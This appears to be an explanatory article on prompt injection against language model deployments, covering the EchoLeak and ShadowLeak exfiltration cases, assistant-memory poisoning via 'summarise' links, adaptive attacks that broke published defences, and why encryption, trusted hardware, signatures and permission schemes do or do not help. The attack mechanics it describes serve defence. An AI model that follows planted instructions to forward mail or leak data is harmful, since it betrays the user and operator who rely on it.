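# Defences against input-based attacks on language model deployments: encryption, human review and their limits

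## What is an input-based attack, and how is a defence against it tested?

An input-based attack is an attempt to change what a language model does through the text it reads. The attacker only has to put text where the model will read it, without breaking into a server or stealing a password. Language models now read text from strangers when they answer email, search company files, screen job applicants and browse the web. The best-known form of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, still puts prompt injection first on its list for language model applications.

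### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces the tokens that come next. In a deployed product, the text in that sequence comes from several sources. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes standing instructions about the assistant's job and its limits. The user types a request. The surrounding software may then fetch relevant documents or a web page. It joins all of this text end to end and passes it to the model.

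The software usually puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a sentence on a web page. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes a model tend to favour the operator's instructions without enforcing it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that mix a developer's instructions with other people's text and have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data.

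Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by restricting the input to a predefined format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this remedy does not carry over to language models, because ordinary prose has no fixed format to check.

The exposure grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools, often over many steps. An agent writes a tool call, which is a request for software to carry out an action such as sending an email. The software performs the action and adds the result to the sequence, which the model reads before writing its next call. Each round adds new text, so an instruction that enters at the third step can affect all the later ones.

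### Jailbreaks, injections and poisoning

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer has ruled out, such as instructions for a weapon. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to turn the system against someone who relies on it. Direct prompt injection is typed into the model's own input box, for instance to make a shop's chatbot disclose the operator's private instructions. Indirect prompt injection arrives in material the model reads for its task, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the user is usually the victim. Usage varies, and Google, in a post of April 2026, treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct injection. When choosing a defence, it is useful to know whether the user is the attacker or the person who needs protection.

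Prompt poisoning is planting such text where the model will read it repeatedly: a prompt template, a tool description, a document store or the assistant's memory. Companies already use it for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft described web pages with a button that offered to summarise the article in the reader's AI assistant. The button's link also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses. The prompts worked better on some assistants than on others. Where they worked, one click could bias answers for weeks.

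Every attack described above changes only the model's input, unlike training-data poisoning, which changes the model itself before deployment.

### EchoLeak

The clearest case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Copilot could read a user's email and any company files the user had access to. An outsider sent the user an ordinary-looking message that contained instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked Copilot about an internal matter, it retrieved the message along with other background material. Copilot followed the instructions, gathered confidential details, and put them into its answer in a form that made the user's program send them to the outsider's server. The user did not have to click on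 anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, that also began with an email but required the victim to click a link.

Reddy and Gujral list three Copilot defences that the attack got past: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which addresses the program could load content from.

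EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database independently gave it 7.5. Microsoft repaired the service in May 2025, before the details came out on 11 June, and reported no known use against customers. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, also lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here refers to the product, since there is no evidence that an attacker ever used the exploit.

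A second case, ShadowLeak, followed within months. This flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool let a crafted email make the tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from the service's own machines, so the logs of the victim's employer might not have shown it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. As in the first case, there was no sign of a campaign against the public when the flaw came to light.

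### What turns up in the wild

The best count for the open web comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They took 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched them for 3,963 telltale phrases. They then sorted the 27,860 matches, largely by hand, to separate live injections from articles about injections. What remained was 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. (A larger total of 15,387 includes finds from targeted searches elsewhere, which add variety but cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is.)

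Few of these injections look like attempts at theft. Site operators had put up about four fifths of the Common Crawl injections, mostly on their own pages. In the larger set, 8,469 were meant to make AI crawlers produce garbage, 4,093 to make them leave personal or copyrighted material alone, 3,096 to expose bots posing as people, and 13 to extract data. In a test of 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise a page, small models given plain text followed the injection 8% of the time, and closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of their trials.

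That is a low rate of harm, but the count is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses anything reworded, disguised or written in another language. Common Crawl also excludes private mailboxes, where an attack like EchoLeak would sit. Google repeated its own scan on successive Common Crawl snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it rated their sophistication as low. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports Google's results alongside those of the security firm Forcepoint, whose researchers found pages with complete payment instructions for any agent able to pay. Forcepoint seems right that an assistant that can send email or move money is a better target than one that can only summarise.

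Rates can be much higher where ordinary people have something to gain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those contained no instruction, only skills or experience invisible to a human reader. By the definition above, this text still counts as injection even though it doesn't look like a command.

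### A mailbox, and five places to defend it

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small company uses an assistant that can search, read, send and forward the mail in her mailbox. She asks it to list the invoices due this week. One of the messages it opens is an invoice from an outside sender that contains a planted instruction to forward all financial mail to an address the sender controls. The software adds the email to the model's input sequence. If the attack works, the next tool call is a request to forward mail. The bookkeeper may still get her list and not notice the attack.

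A defence can act at five places along this path:

1. Transmission. Encryption can keep others from reading or altering the email on its way, and a signature can confirm who sent it.
2. Input. Before the model reads the email, a detector (a classifier that looks for attacks in what the model reads) can block it, or software can label it as outside material.
3. Model. The developer can train the model to treat a document as information and to keep to the user's request.
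4. Action. When the model asks to forward the mail, ordinary software can refuse because the address lies outside the company. This is external enforcement: the rule sits outside the model, and the model's text cannot change it.
5. Human approval. The bookkeeper sees the proposed action and must approve it before it takes effect. Some systems give this job to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

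Copilot's injection classifier was at the second of these places, and its link filter and loading rule were at the fourth. Copilot had no defence at the fifth, because the leak required no decision from the user.

### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a tester sends the mailbox assistant 200 invoices with planted instructions and it forwards the financial mail ten times, the rate is 5%.

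A low success rate can mislead when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failure and a defender can notice many odd invoices, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it shows why a 1% success rate, which would be excellent for a spam filter, may be poor for a system that can give away a company's accounts.

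Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with a defence switched on. Any report of a low attack success rate should also give utility, because a defence can stop attacks by blocking legitimate work too. For example, an assistant that refuses to open email will never forward the wrong message, but it also can't list the invoices in a user's inbox.

Two further measures apply to any detector or person that sorts harmful items from harmless ones: the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items blocked, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful items let through. The share of alarms that are false also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, and screens 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contain hidden text, the proportion that Zhang and colleagues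 found. It would catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so just over half of its alarms would be false. Among a million web pages, about eight would carry an injection at the rate in the Common Crawl count. The detector would catch perhaps seven of them and also flag some 10,000 harmless pages.

When Google scanned for prompt injections, a simple search turned up mostly research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Removing these took a second pass with a language model and a third by human reviewers.

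### Static and adaptive tests

Researchers commonly test such attacks on agents in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. The simulation lets them run attacks without touching anyone's real mail. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The tester plants text in something the agent will read through its tools and runs the agent, and the environment automatically checks what the agent did. The mailbox example could be tested this way with little change.

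A test that uses AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks is static, because the attacks were written before the defence and don't change in response to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against the particular defence being tested. Most published defences have been evaluated with static tests, or with general-purpose automated attacks that weren't adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other institutions, examined how reliable those results were. It covered 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. They were of four types: special wording in the prompt, training against known attacks, detectors, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know.

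The attacks used four families of method, which all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one did, and revises the best.

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes of token would help. The authors found these unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it for progress.
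- Automated search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, generation after generation, somewhat as a breeder selects plants.
- Human attackers took part through an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges in AgentDojo. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, then try again.

The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The attacks defeated markers, secret codes, detectors and specially trained models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that, on a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

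The 100% is a collective figure, because a scenario counted as lost if anyone in the contest found a way through. It is not the typical contestant's success rate, and hundreds of people are a larger attacking force than one search program. The collective figure is still more relevant to a defender, because an attacker needs only one text that works and can pass it on to others.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, which is a reason not to read 90% as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed. The paper assumes ample computing power, and in its tests of detectors the search program could see the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails an invoice to a bookkeeper cannot see that score. But a stranger can often subscribe to the same commercial assistant and practise attacks on it, and the contestants broke every challenge even when they had limited information about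 the system. The paper also defends its assumption about attackers as the normal one in computer security, where a defence does not count as strong if it works only while the attacker is ignorant or short of money.

Two limits on the results are harder to dismiss. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmark that suited it, so readers cannot use their figures to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences uses fixed rules to restrict an agent's actions or requires a person to approve them. The study therefore provides strong evidence about the second and third places in the list above, but little evidence about the fourth and fifth.

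A single successful attack proves that a defence is broken. If every attack tested fails, another might still work, so the most an evaluation can do, in the paper's words, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". An attack success rate of 1% therefore means little without knowing who was attacking, how many tries they had, and whether they knew what defence they faced.

Later tests by Cisco, which sells security products, gave similar results for newer models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports results for 15 commercial models, tested with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate after a refusal. The attacker wrote to the model directly, so these attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to a planted email. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single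 prompts to 24.7% in conversations, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6% to 16.2%, but three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single prompts. Because neither kind of test always gave the higher success rate, a buyer cannot estimate a model's resistance to conversations by adding a safety margin to its single-prompt figure.

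## Does encrypting the input stop a prompt attack?

Encryption does not stop the attack on the bookkeeper's mailbox. It turns readable text (plaintext) into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. The sender of the poisoned invoice doesn't need the key because they wrote the plaintext, and the model has to work on that plaintext, or on something mathematically equivalent to it, to be useful.

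Encryption stops some other attacks on the input, mainly those by people who relay the text to the model or run the machines that process it. Its protection depends on where the text is unencrypted along the way and whether the scheme detects changes to the text as well as hiding it.

### In transit and at rest

Encryption in transit protects data as it travels between two machines. Browsers and apps use a protocol called TLS, in which the two machines agree on a fresh key and encrypt everything they exchange. An internet provider or the owner of a wireless network can still see which server the user's machine contacted, when, and roughly how much data passed, but not the prompt or the reply. The server decrypts everything, so the company that runs the model can see the whole conversation.

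TLS does stop one input-based attack. Without it, someone who controls a network could add a sentence to a web page while an assistant was fetching it, and the model would read the sentence as part of the page. With TLS, the altered data fails a check and the assistant's software discards it. But TLS doesn't stop injections that the page's owner put there, which were most of those in the Common Crawl count.

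Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as a mailbox, a document store or an assistant's saved memory. A thief who steals a disk or copies a backup learns little more than how much data it holds. If the scheme also checks for changes, it stops someone who can write to the disk but lacks the key from planting text in a prompt template. It does not help when the planted text arrives through the application. The "summarise" buttons that Microsoft described wrote to the assistant's memory through the assistant itself, whose software would encrypt the new entry like any other.

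Some mail programs encrypt each message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it. The sender needs only the recipient's public key, which people give out freely, so an attacker can send an encrypted invoice as easily as a supplier can. Encryption also helps the attacker a little, because the mail company can't scan the message.

### The argument in symbols

The model *f* takes a full input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). In the mailbox example, *x* contains the operator's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the text of her emails. Let *x*′ be the same input with the planted instruction in one invoice. Suppose the attack works, so that *f*(*x*′) is a tool call that forwards the financial mail.

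With ordinary encryption, software decrypts the input before the model runs. A usable encryption scheme must satisfy Dec(Enc(*x*′)) = *x*′, where Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts. The model therefore receives the same input, *x*′, and produces the same output, *f*(*x*′), as it would without encryption.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. This looks more promising, because the server never has the planted instruction in readable form. The server applies an operation, Eval, that carries out *f* on the ciphertext, and the user's device decrypts the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, give the property that makes such a scheme useful:

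Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) ≈ *f*(*x*)

In some schemes, the two sides are exactly equal. If *x*′ replaces *x*, the right-hand side becomes *f*(*x*′), the request to forward the mail. The bookkeeper's device decrypts this request and her mail software carries it out. The hijack works as before, except that the company running the server can no longer see it.

The argument holds however the attack works, because encryption has to leave the model's output unchanged for every input. A scheme that changed the output only for poisoned inputs would have to tell them from clean ones, which is the original problem. If the model chooses its words partly at random, encryption has to leave the probabilities unchanged, so an attack that succeeds in 5% of attempts without encryption should also succeed in 5% with it.

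The "≈" is there because approximate schemes introduce errors, which could make a borderline attack fail or succeed. Designers try to keep these errors too small to change the model's answers. Errors large enough to disrupt attacks reliably would probably disrupt legitimate work too.

### Secrecy without integrity

An encryption scheme can stop outsiders from reading a text (confidentiality) without stopping them from changing it unnoticed (integrity). One simple kind of cipher combines each bit of the message *m* with a bit of a secret key stream *k*, giving *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ flips a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. If an intermediary flips a bit of *c*, the same bit of *m* is flipped after decryption. An intermediary who correctly guesses that a certain position holds the amount 100 can therefore change it to 900 without decrypting the message.

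Authenticated encryption prevents an intermediary from altering a message undetected. The sender's software computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and sends it with the message. The receiver's software checks the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match. An intermediary without the key cannot make a valid tag for altered text. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, works this way, and the current version of TLS permits only authenticated encryption.

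A valid tag shows that the text has not changed since someone with the key encrypted it, but not that this person meant well. In the mailbox example, authenticated encryption guarantees that the invoice arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. Signatures can also prove who wrote the text, but that helps only if the model or the software around it treats authors differently.

### Trusted execution environments

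TLS encryption ends at the server, where the prompt normally sits in memory as plaintext. A trusted execution environment is hardware that protects data while a program is using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes one that joins an Intel processor to NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of a language model's arithmetic. The processor encrypts one virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and data travels encrypted to and between the GPUs. The hardware detects attempts to corrupt or rearrange the protected memory. It also produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so a customer can check which program will receive a prompt before sending it (attestation).

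The design keeps out the cloud company's administrators, other customers on the same machine and people with physical access to it, though they can still observe the timing and volume of traffic. The program inside works on plaintext, so if it logs prompts for its operator, it will still do so. Attestation therefore protects a customer only if someone has examined what the measured program does.

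Such an environment stops an administrator from adding a sentence to the operator's instructions or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The poisoned invoice still reaches the model, because attestation covers the software loaded at launch and the invoice arrives later, as data.

In measurements from mid-2026 on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with software as shipped. They compared runs on the same machine and disks, switching only the protection on or off. Much of the loss came from the way the processor hands tasks to the GPU. Each hand-over took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, and one simulated step of text generation needed about 181 of them, so the step took 2.41 times as long. When the software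 recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as a single task, the step took 1.04 times as long. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, and they measured the slowdown but did not test whether the protection works.

Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla Anonym found a larger slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested a rented Google Cloud machine with a single H100, an older GPU. In confidential mode, the wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 27.8% for one with 30 billion. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential figure instead of the normal one.) The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

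The workload explains part of the spread. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on H100 and H200 GPUs the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches, and shrinks as inputs and batches grow, because arithmetic inside the GPU takes up more of the time. When several GPUs share a model, long inputs can have high overhead because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. Asad and Grunseid list jobs with long inputs and short outputs among those that incur the 30–40% overhead. A mailbox assistant that reads long messages and writes brief tool calls is one such job, so its operator should not assume an overhead of 1–3% without a trial.

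### Multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits the input among several parties so that none of them holds it. Zhu and colleagues use the two-party form, which splits a number *r* into two shares, *r*₀ and *r*₁, that each look random alone but add up to *r* modulo a power of two. Modulo 16, for example, 7 could become 12 and 11, which add up to 23, and 23 − 16 = 7.

To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication requires the parties to communicate. They prepare shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal α = *x* − *a* and β = *y* − *b*, which disclose nothing because *a* and *b* are random, and then compute shares of

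*xy* = *c* + α*b* + β*a* + αβ

A language model needs billions of multiplications. It also needs functions that take many rounds of messages, so the parties end up exchanging gigabytes.

No party can read the input as long as the parties don't pool their shares. In some systems the user's device is one of the parties, while others rely on outside servers that the user must trust not to collude. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems based on multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both, and notes that such systems can still leak the length of the input, the number of tokens and the volume of communication. The table gives published costs from the review for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

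| System | Parties | Time | Data exchanged | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two, plus a dealer that supplies random values in advance | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB per pass | Excludes preparation, which needs 255–419 GB of key material per query |
| PUMA | Three | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token | Fast local network; excludes reading the prompt |
| BumbleBee | Two, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | Ordinary processors; end to end |

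Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable, so the rows are not a ranking.

Splitting the input doesn't stop prompt injection, because the parties still jointly compute *f*(*x*′). In the basic form it doesn't prevent tampering either, because a party can add 5 to the hidden number by adding 5 to its own share. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, and only four are designed to withstand parties that break it.

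### How a transformer runs on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that servers won't collude. Much of the work applying it to language models uses CKKS, a scheme that computes approximately on encrypted decimal numbers. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CKKS to build Themis, which runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and this version has 32 layers.

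1. Packing. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the 4,096 numbers that represent each one, and encrypts them. A CKKS ciphertext has many slots (32,768 at Themis's settings), and one operation acts on all of them at once. A prompt of 128 tokens comes to 524,288 numbers, enough to fill 16 ciphertexts at one number per slot.
2. Matrix products. The server can add ciphertexts, multiply them and rotate the contents of their slots. This is enough to multiply an encrypted vector *x* by a matrix *A* of weights, which the server holds in plaintext. It rotates *x* one place at a time, multiplies each rotated copy by the matching diagonal of *A*, and adds up the results: *Ax* = Σ*ₖ* D*ₖ*(*A*) ⊙ ρ*ᵏ*(*x*). Here D*ₖ* is the *k*th diagonal, ρ*ᵏ* rotates by *k* places and ⊙ multiplies slot by slot.
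3. Polynomial stand-ins. To decide how much each token should draw on the others, a transformer uses softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax needs exponentials and division, and CKKS has neither, so the designers substitute polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.
4. Bootstrapping. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels in the ciphertext. When few levels remain, an operation called bootstrapping restores them without decrypting the data. Bootstrapping is slow and adds a little error.
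5. Return. After the last layer, the server sends back a ciphertext, which the user's device decrypts to get the next token.

The stand-in for softmax takes the most care. A polynomial is accurate only over a limited range, and a wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels. Themis therefore divides the scores by 2*ᵏ*, applies a polynomial for the exponential over the resulting narrow range, and restores the original scale in *k* rounds with the identity

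softmax(2*x*)*ᵢ* = softmax(*x*)*ᵢ*² / Σ*ⱼ* softmax(*x*)*ⱼ*²

A second polynomial, for the inverse square root, replaces the division. Most of the middle layers need two rounds, and the last layer needs five. Fan and colleagues set each range from the values they saw on ordinary text, plus a margin of 20%, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee every input will stay within range. Unusual text, whether or not an attacker planted it, might therefore produce unreliable output.

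Homomorphic encryption also makes the data much larger. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* that a 16-bit weight becomes about 110 times larger when encrypted. The intermediate results that one GPU sends to another for 1,024 tokens take up about 2 MB in plaintext and 1.3 GB when encrypted.

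### How long it takes

Themis took 366.4 seconds of server computation for a 128-token input on one H100 GPU and used 58.9 GiB of GPU memory at peak. THOR, an earlier design that Fan and colleagues adapted from a much smaller model for comparison, took 1,651.9 seconds with the same model, input and hardware. Much of the speedup came from reusing weights. The server has to convert weights into a suitable form before multiplying ciphertexts by them, and Themis cut the time for this from 30.33 seconds to 1.07 seconds in the layer Fan and colleagues measured.

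Those six minutes cover one pass over an input about the length of a short email, and that pass produces a single token, not a full reply. The figure leaves out encryption and other preparation on the user's device. The paper is an unfinished preprint, with placeholders where the accuracy of the encrypted run should be. It reports that the polynomial stand-ins alone, run without encryption, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 12.67 to 12.79. Three encrypted runs on one test prompt all gave the expected next token.

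The latest figures for longer replies come from *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which combines CKKS with a second scheme, TFHE. TFHE handles numbers one at a time through lookup tables, which suits the steps of text generation where CKKS would leave most of its slots empty. Yu and colleagues estimated that a Llama 3 model of the same size on one A100, a GPU older than the H100, would take 5.18 minutes per new token with a 512-token context and 6.79 minutes with a context of about 8,000 tokens. They added up measurements of separate modules to get these times, which exclude processing the prompt. At the lower figure, generating a 40-token request to forward some mail would take about three and a half hours.

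Running larger models privately is even less practical. The largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) that Das and colleagues found running under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. The field reached that size in 2024 and has not passed it since. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much to run privately as in plaintext.

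### A server that cannot read the prompt

Homomorphic encryption also lacks the integrity protection that authenticated encryption provides. Yu and colleagues show in their summary of CKKS that adding the ciphertexts of two messages gives a valid ciphertext of their sum and doesn't require the secret key. A dishonest server could multiply some slots of a prompt by zero and add its own numbers, replacing part of the text without reading any of it, and the result would decrypt normally. An authentication tag that flagged every change would also flag the computation the user asked for, because that computation changes the ciphertext. TLS can protect the ciphertext from outsiders on its way to the server, but it can't stop the server from changing it.

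Fan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the agreed computation but may try to learn the prompt from what it observes. That assumption is reasonable for a company that customers trust to do its job but not to keep secrets, but it doesn't cover a company whose machines an intruder controls. Homomorphic encryption shares this weakness with ordinary plaintext services, so a buyer should not expect it to detect tampering by the server.

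The encryption also makes an ordinary detector useless. A secure scheme makes the ciphertexts of any two inputs of equal length look alike to anyone without the key, so a detector that examines ciphertexts on the server would flag poisoned emails as often as clean ones, and one with a 1% false positive rate would catch 1% of the attacks.

The server could run the detector under encryption, as Eval(*D*, Enc(*x*)), where *D* is the detector. But the verdict would also be encrypted, so the server could not act on it, and the user's device would have to decrypt it and decide what to do. The extra encrypted computation would add delay. It would be simpler to scan the text on the user's device before encrypting it, provided the device can run a good detector and keep it up to date. Rules about actions would have to move to the device too, since the tool call first appears in plaintext there.

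This loss of oversight is more serious for jailbreaks. The attacker holds the key, so they can refine an attack over hundreds of tries without the provider seeing the prompts or the results. A trusted execution environment avoids much of this problem because a detector can run inside it, next to the model, on plaintext that the cloud company's staff cannot read.

### What encryption is worth having for

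Encryption won't stop the poisoned invoice, but the bookkeeper still has good reason to want it, because her prompts and emails contain bank details and customers' names. TLS and encrypted storage protect these from eavesdroppers and thieves, and authenticated encryption prevents anyone on the network from rewriting a prompt or a tool's reply. Any assistant that handles company mail should have these routine protections.

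A trusted execution environment suits a company that rents its computing and doesn't want the cloud provider's staff to see or alter the data being processed. With the measured overhead, it could support an interactive assistant. Homomorphic encryption can't do that yet, but it suits jobs that need a single pass over a short text and can wait several minutes for the answer, such as assigning one label to a medical note that must not leave the clinic in readable form.

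## Can signatures, markers or secret codes show the model which text to trust?

A mark can show which text to trust if ordinary software checks it and acts on the result. A mark that the model has to recognise and follow is weaker, because it is more text in the same stream and the planted text can compete with it. Several of the methods below use random codes or cryptographic tags, but these have the strength of cryptography only if software, rather than the model, checks them.

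### Signatures and authentication codes

The tag in authenticated encryption is a message authentication code, which software can also attach to unencrypted text. HMAC is a common way to build one. The sender and receiver share one secret key, which they use to create and check the code. With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails with either method.

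Both checks need exact arithmetic on every bit of the message. Ordinary software does this almost instantly, but a model that predicts likely tokens can't do it reliably. An attacker can add a line to an email claiming that its signature is valid, and the model can't confirm whether it is.

*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) proposes a defence called Shield for cases where an application sits between the user and the model and might rewrite the user's queries. Users sign their queries, and a program outside the model handles the signatures. A language model then compares the meaning of the application's prompt with that of the signed query. The signature guarantees that the query is intact, but the comparison is only as reliable as the model that makes it.

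Signatures do little to protect the bookkeeper from the poisoned invoice. Mail services commonly sign outgoing mail on behalf of the sender's domain, so her software can often confirm which domain an invoice came from. But the attacker is an outside sender using their own address, so the poisoned invoice would have a valid signature.

### Permissions attached to each request

Chan (2025), in *Encrypted Prompt*, proposes attaching a statement of permissions to every request and having the server check it before any tool call runs. In the bookkeeper's case it would work like this:

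1. She asks for a list of the invoices due this week. Her device works out what she may do at the moment, using facts such as whether she entered her password in the last five minutes.
2. The device attaches the result to her request, between two special markers, along with a public key. Here the permission covers searching and reading mail but not forwarding it.
3. The server reads the permission and checks it against the key.
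4. The model opens the poisoned invoice and writes a tool call to forward the financial mail.
5. The server finds that forwarding is outside the permission. It refuses the call or asks her for further verification.

The permission can be a single level (1 for reading, 2 for changing things), a list with a yes or no for each tool, or a graph of which tools may follow which. The server doesn't consult the model in the last step, so the planted text can't influence that step by persuading the model. A fake permission in the invoice should have no effect either, as long as the server looks for permissions only in the bookkeeper's request.

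Despite the name, the design doesn't depend on hiding the permission. It doesn't matter if someone sees that the bookkeeper's request allows reading mail, as long as nobody can change it to allow sending.

The key check that Chan describes doesn't prevent an intermediary from changing a permission, because public keys are not secret. Each permission has its own public key, and the server compares the attached key with the private key it holds for that permission. An intermediary who changes the permission from reading to sending can attach the public key for sending, and the server will find a match.

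A sound version would have a trusted program sign the permission with a private key that the intermediary doesn't have:

σ = Sign(permission, user, session, expiry)

The server would check σ with the public key, confirm that the user and session are the ones it is serving, and reject the permission if it has expired. If the signature covered only the permission, an attacker could copy a signed "may send mail" from anybody's request and attach it to the bookkeeper's. Including the user means a copied permission works only for that user's account, and including the session prevents last week's permission from being reused today. The expiry time limits reuse within the session, but the permission still allows any number of emails until it expires, unless the system ties each approval to one action.

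It also matters who signs the permission. Chan has the user's device determine the permission and calls this the design's only drawback. But in one of the paper's scenarios the user is malicious, and a malicious user who controls the device could make it sign anything. The company's login service would be a safer signer. If the same server issues and checks the permissions, it could keep them in its own records without cryptography. Chan prefers attaching them to each request because keeping a device and a server synchronised takes more network traffic and hardware.

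*Encrypted Prompt* reports no experiment. Chan works through three scenarios (a malicious user, a malicious web page and a faulty model) and argues that the forbidden call would fail in each. That argument holds if the server's check is correct, and is then a stronger assurance than a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. But the paper gives no evidence on utility. Chan says the method avoids over-refusal because the permissions are set in advance, yet a permission set too low would block legitimate work or make the bookkeeper enter her password repeatedly.

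Chan acknowledges that harmful actions still run if the permissions allow them. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to forward this week's invoices to her accountant. Her request must include permission to forward mail, which the planted instruction can use to send the same invoices to the attacker. Read-only permission still leaves some risk. The planted text could make the assistant list the wrong bank account for a real supplier, and the server would detect no forbidden tool call.

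### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) relies on the model to distinguish the user's commands from planted ones. A program called the encoder replaces "delete", or any phrase with that meaning, in the user's commands with a nonsense word. Suo adjusted a model to produce a working deletion command when it reads the nonsense word and an invalid one when it reads an ordinary request to delete. Text from an email doesn't go through the encoder, so a planted request to delete files should produce an invalid command.

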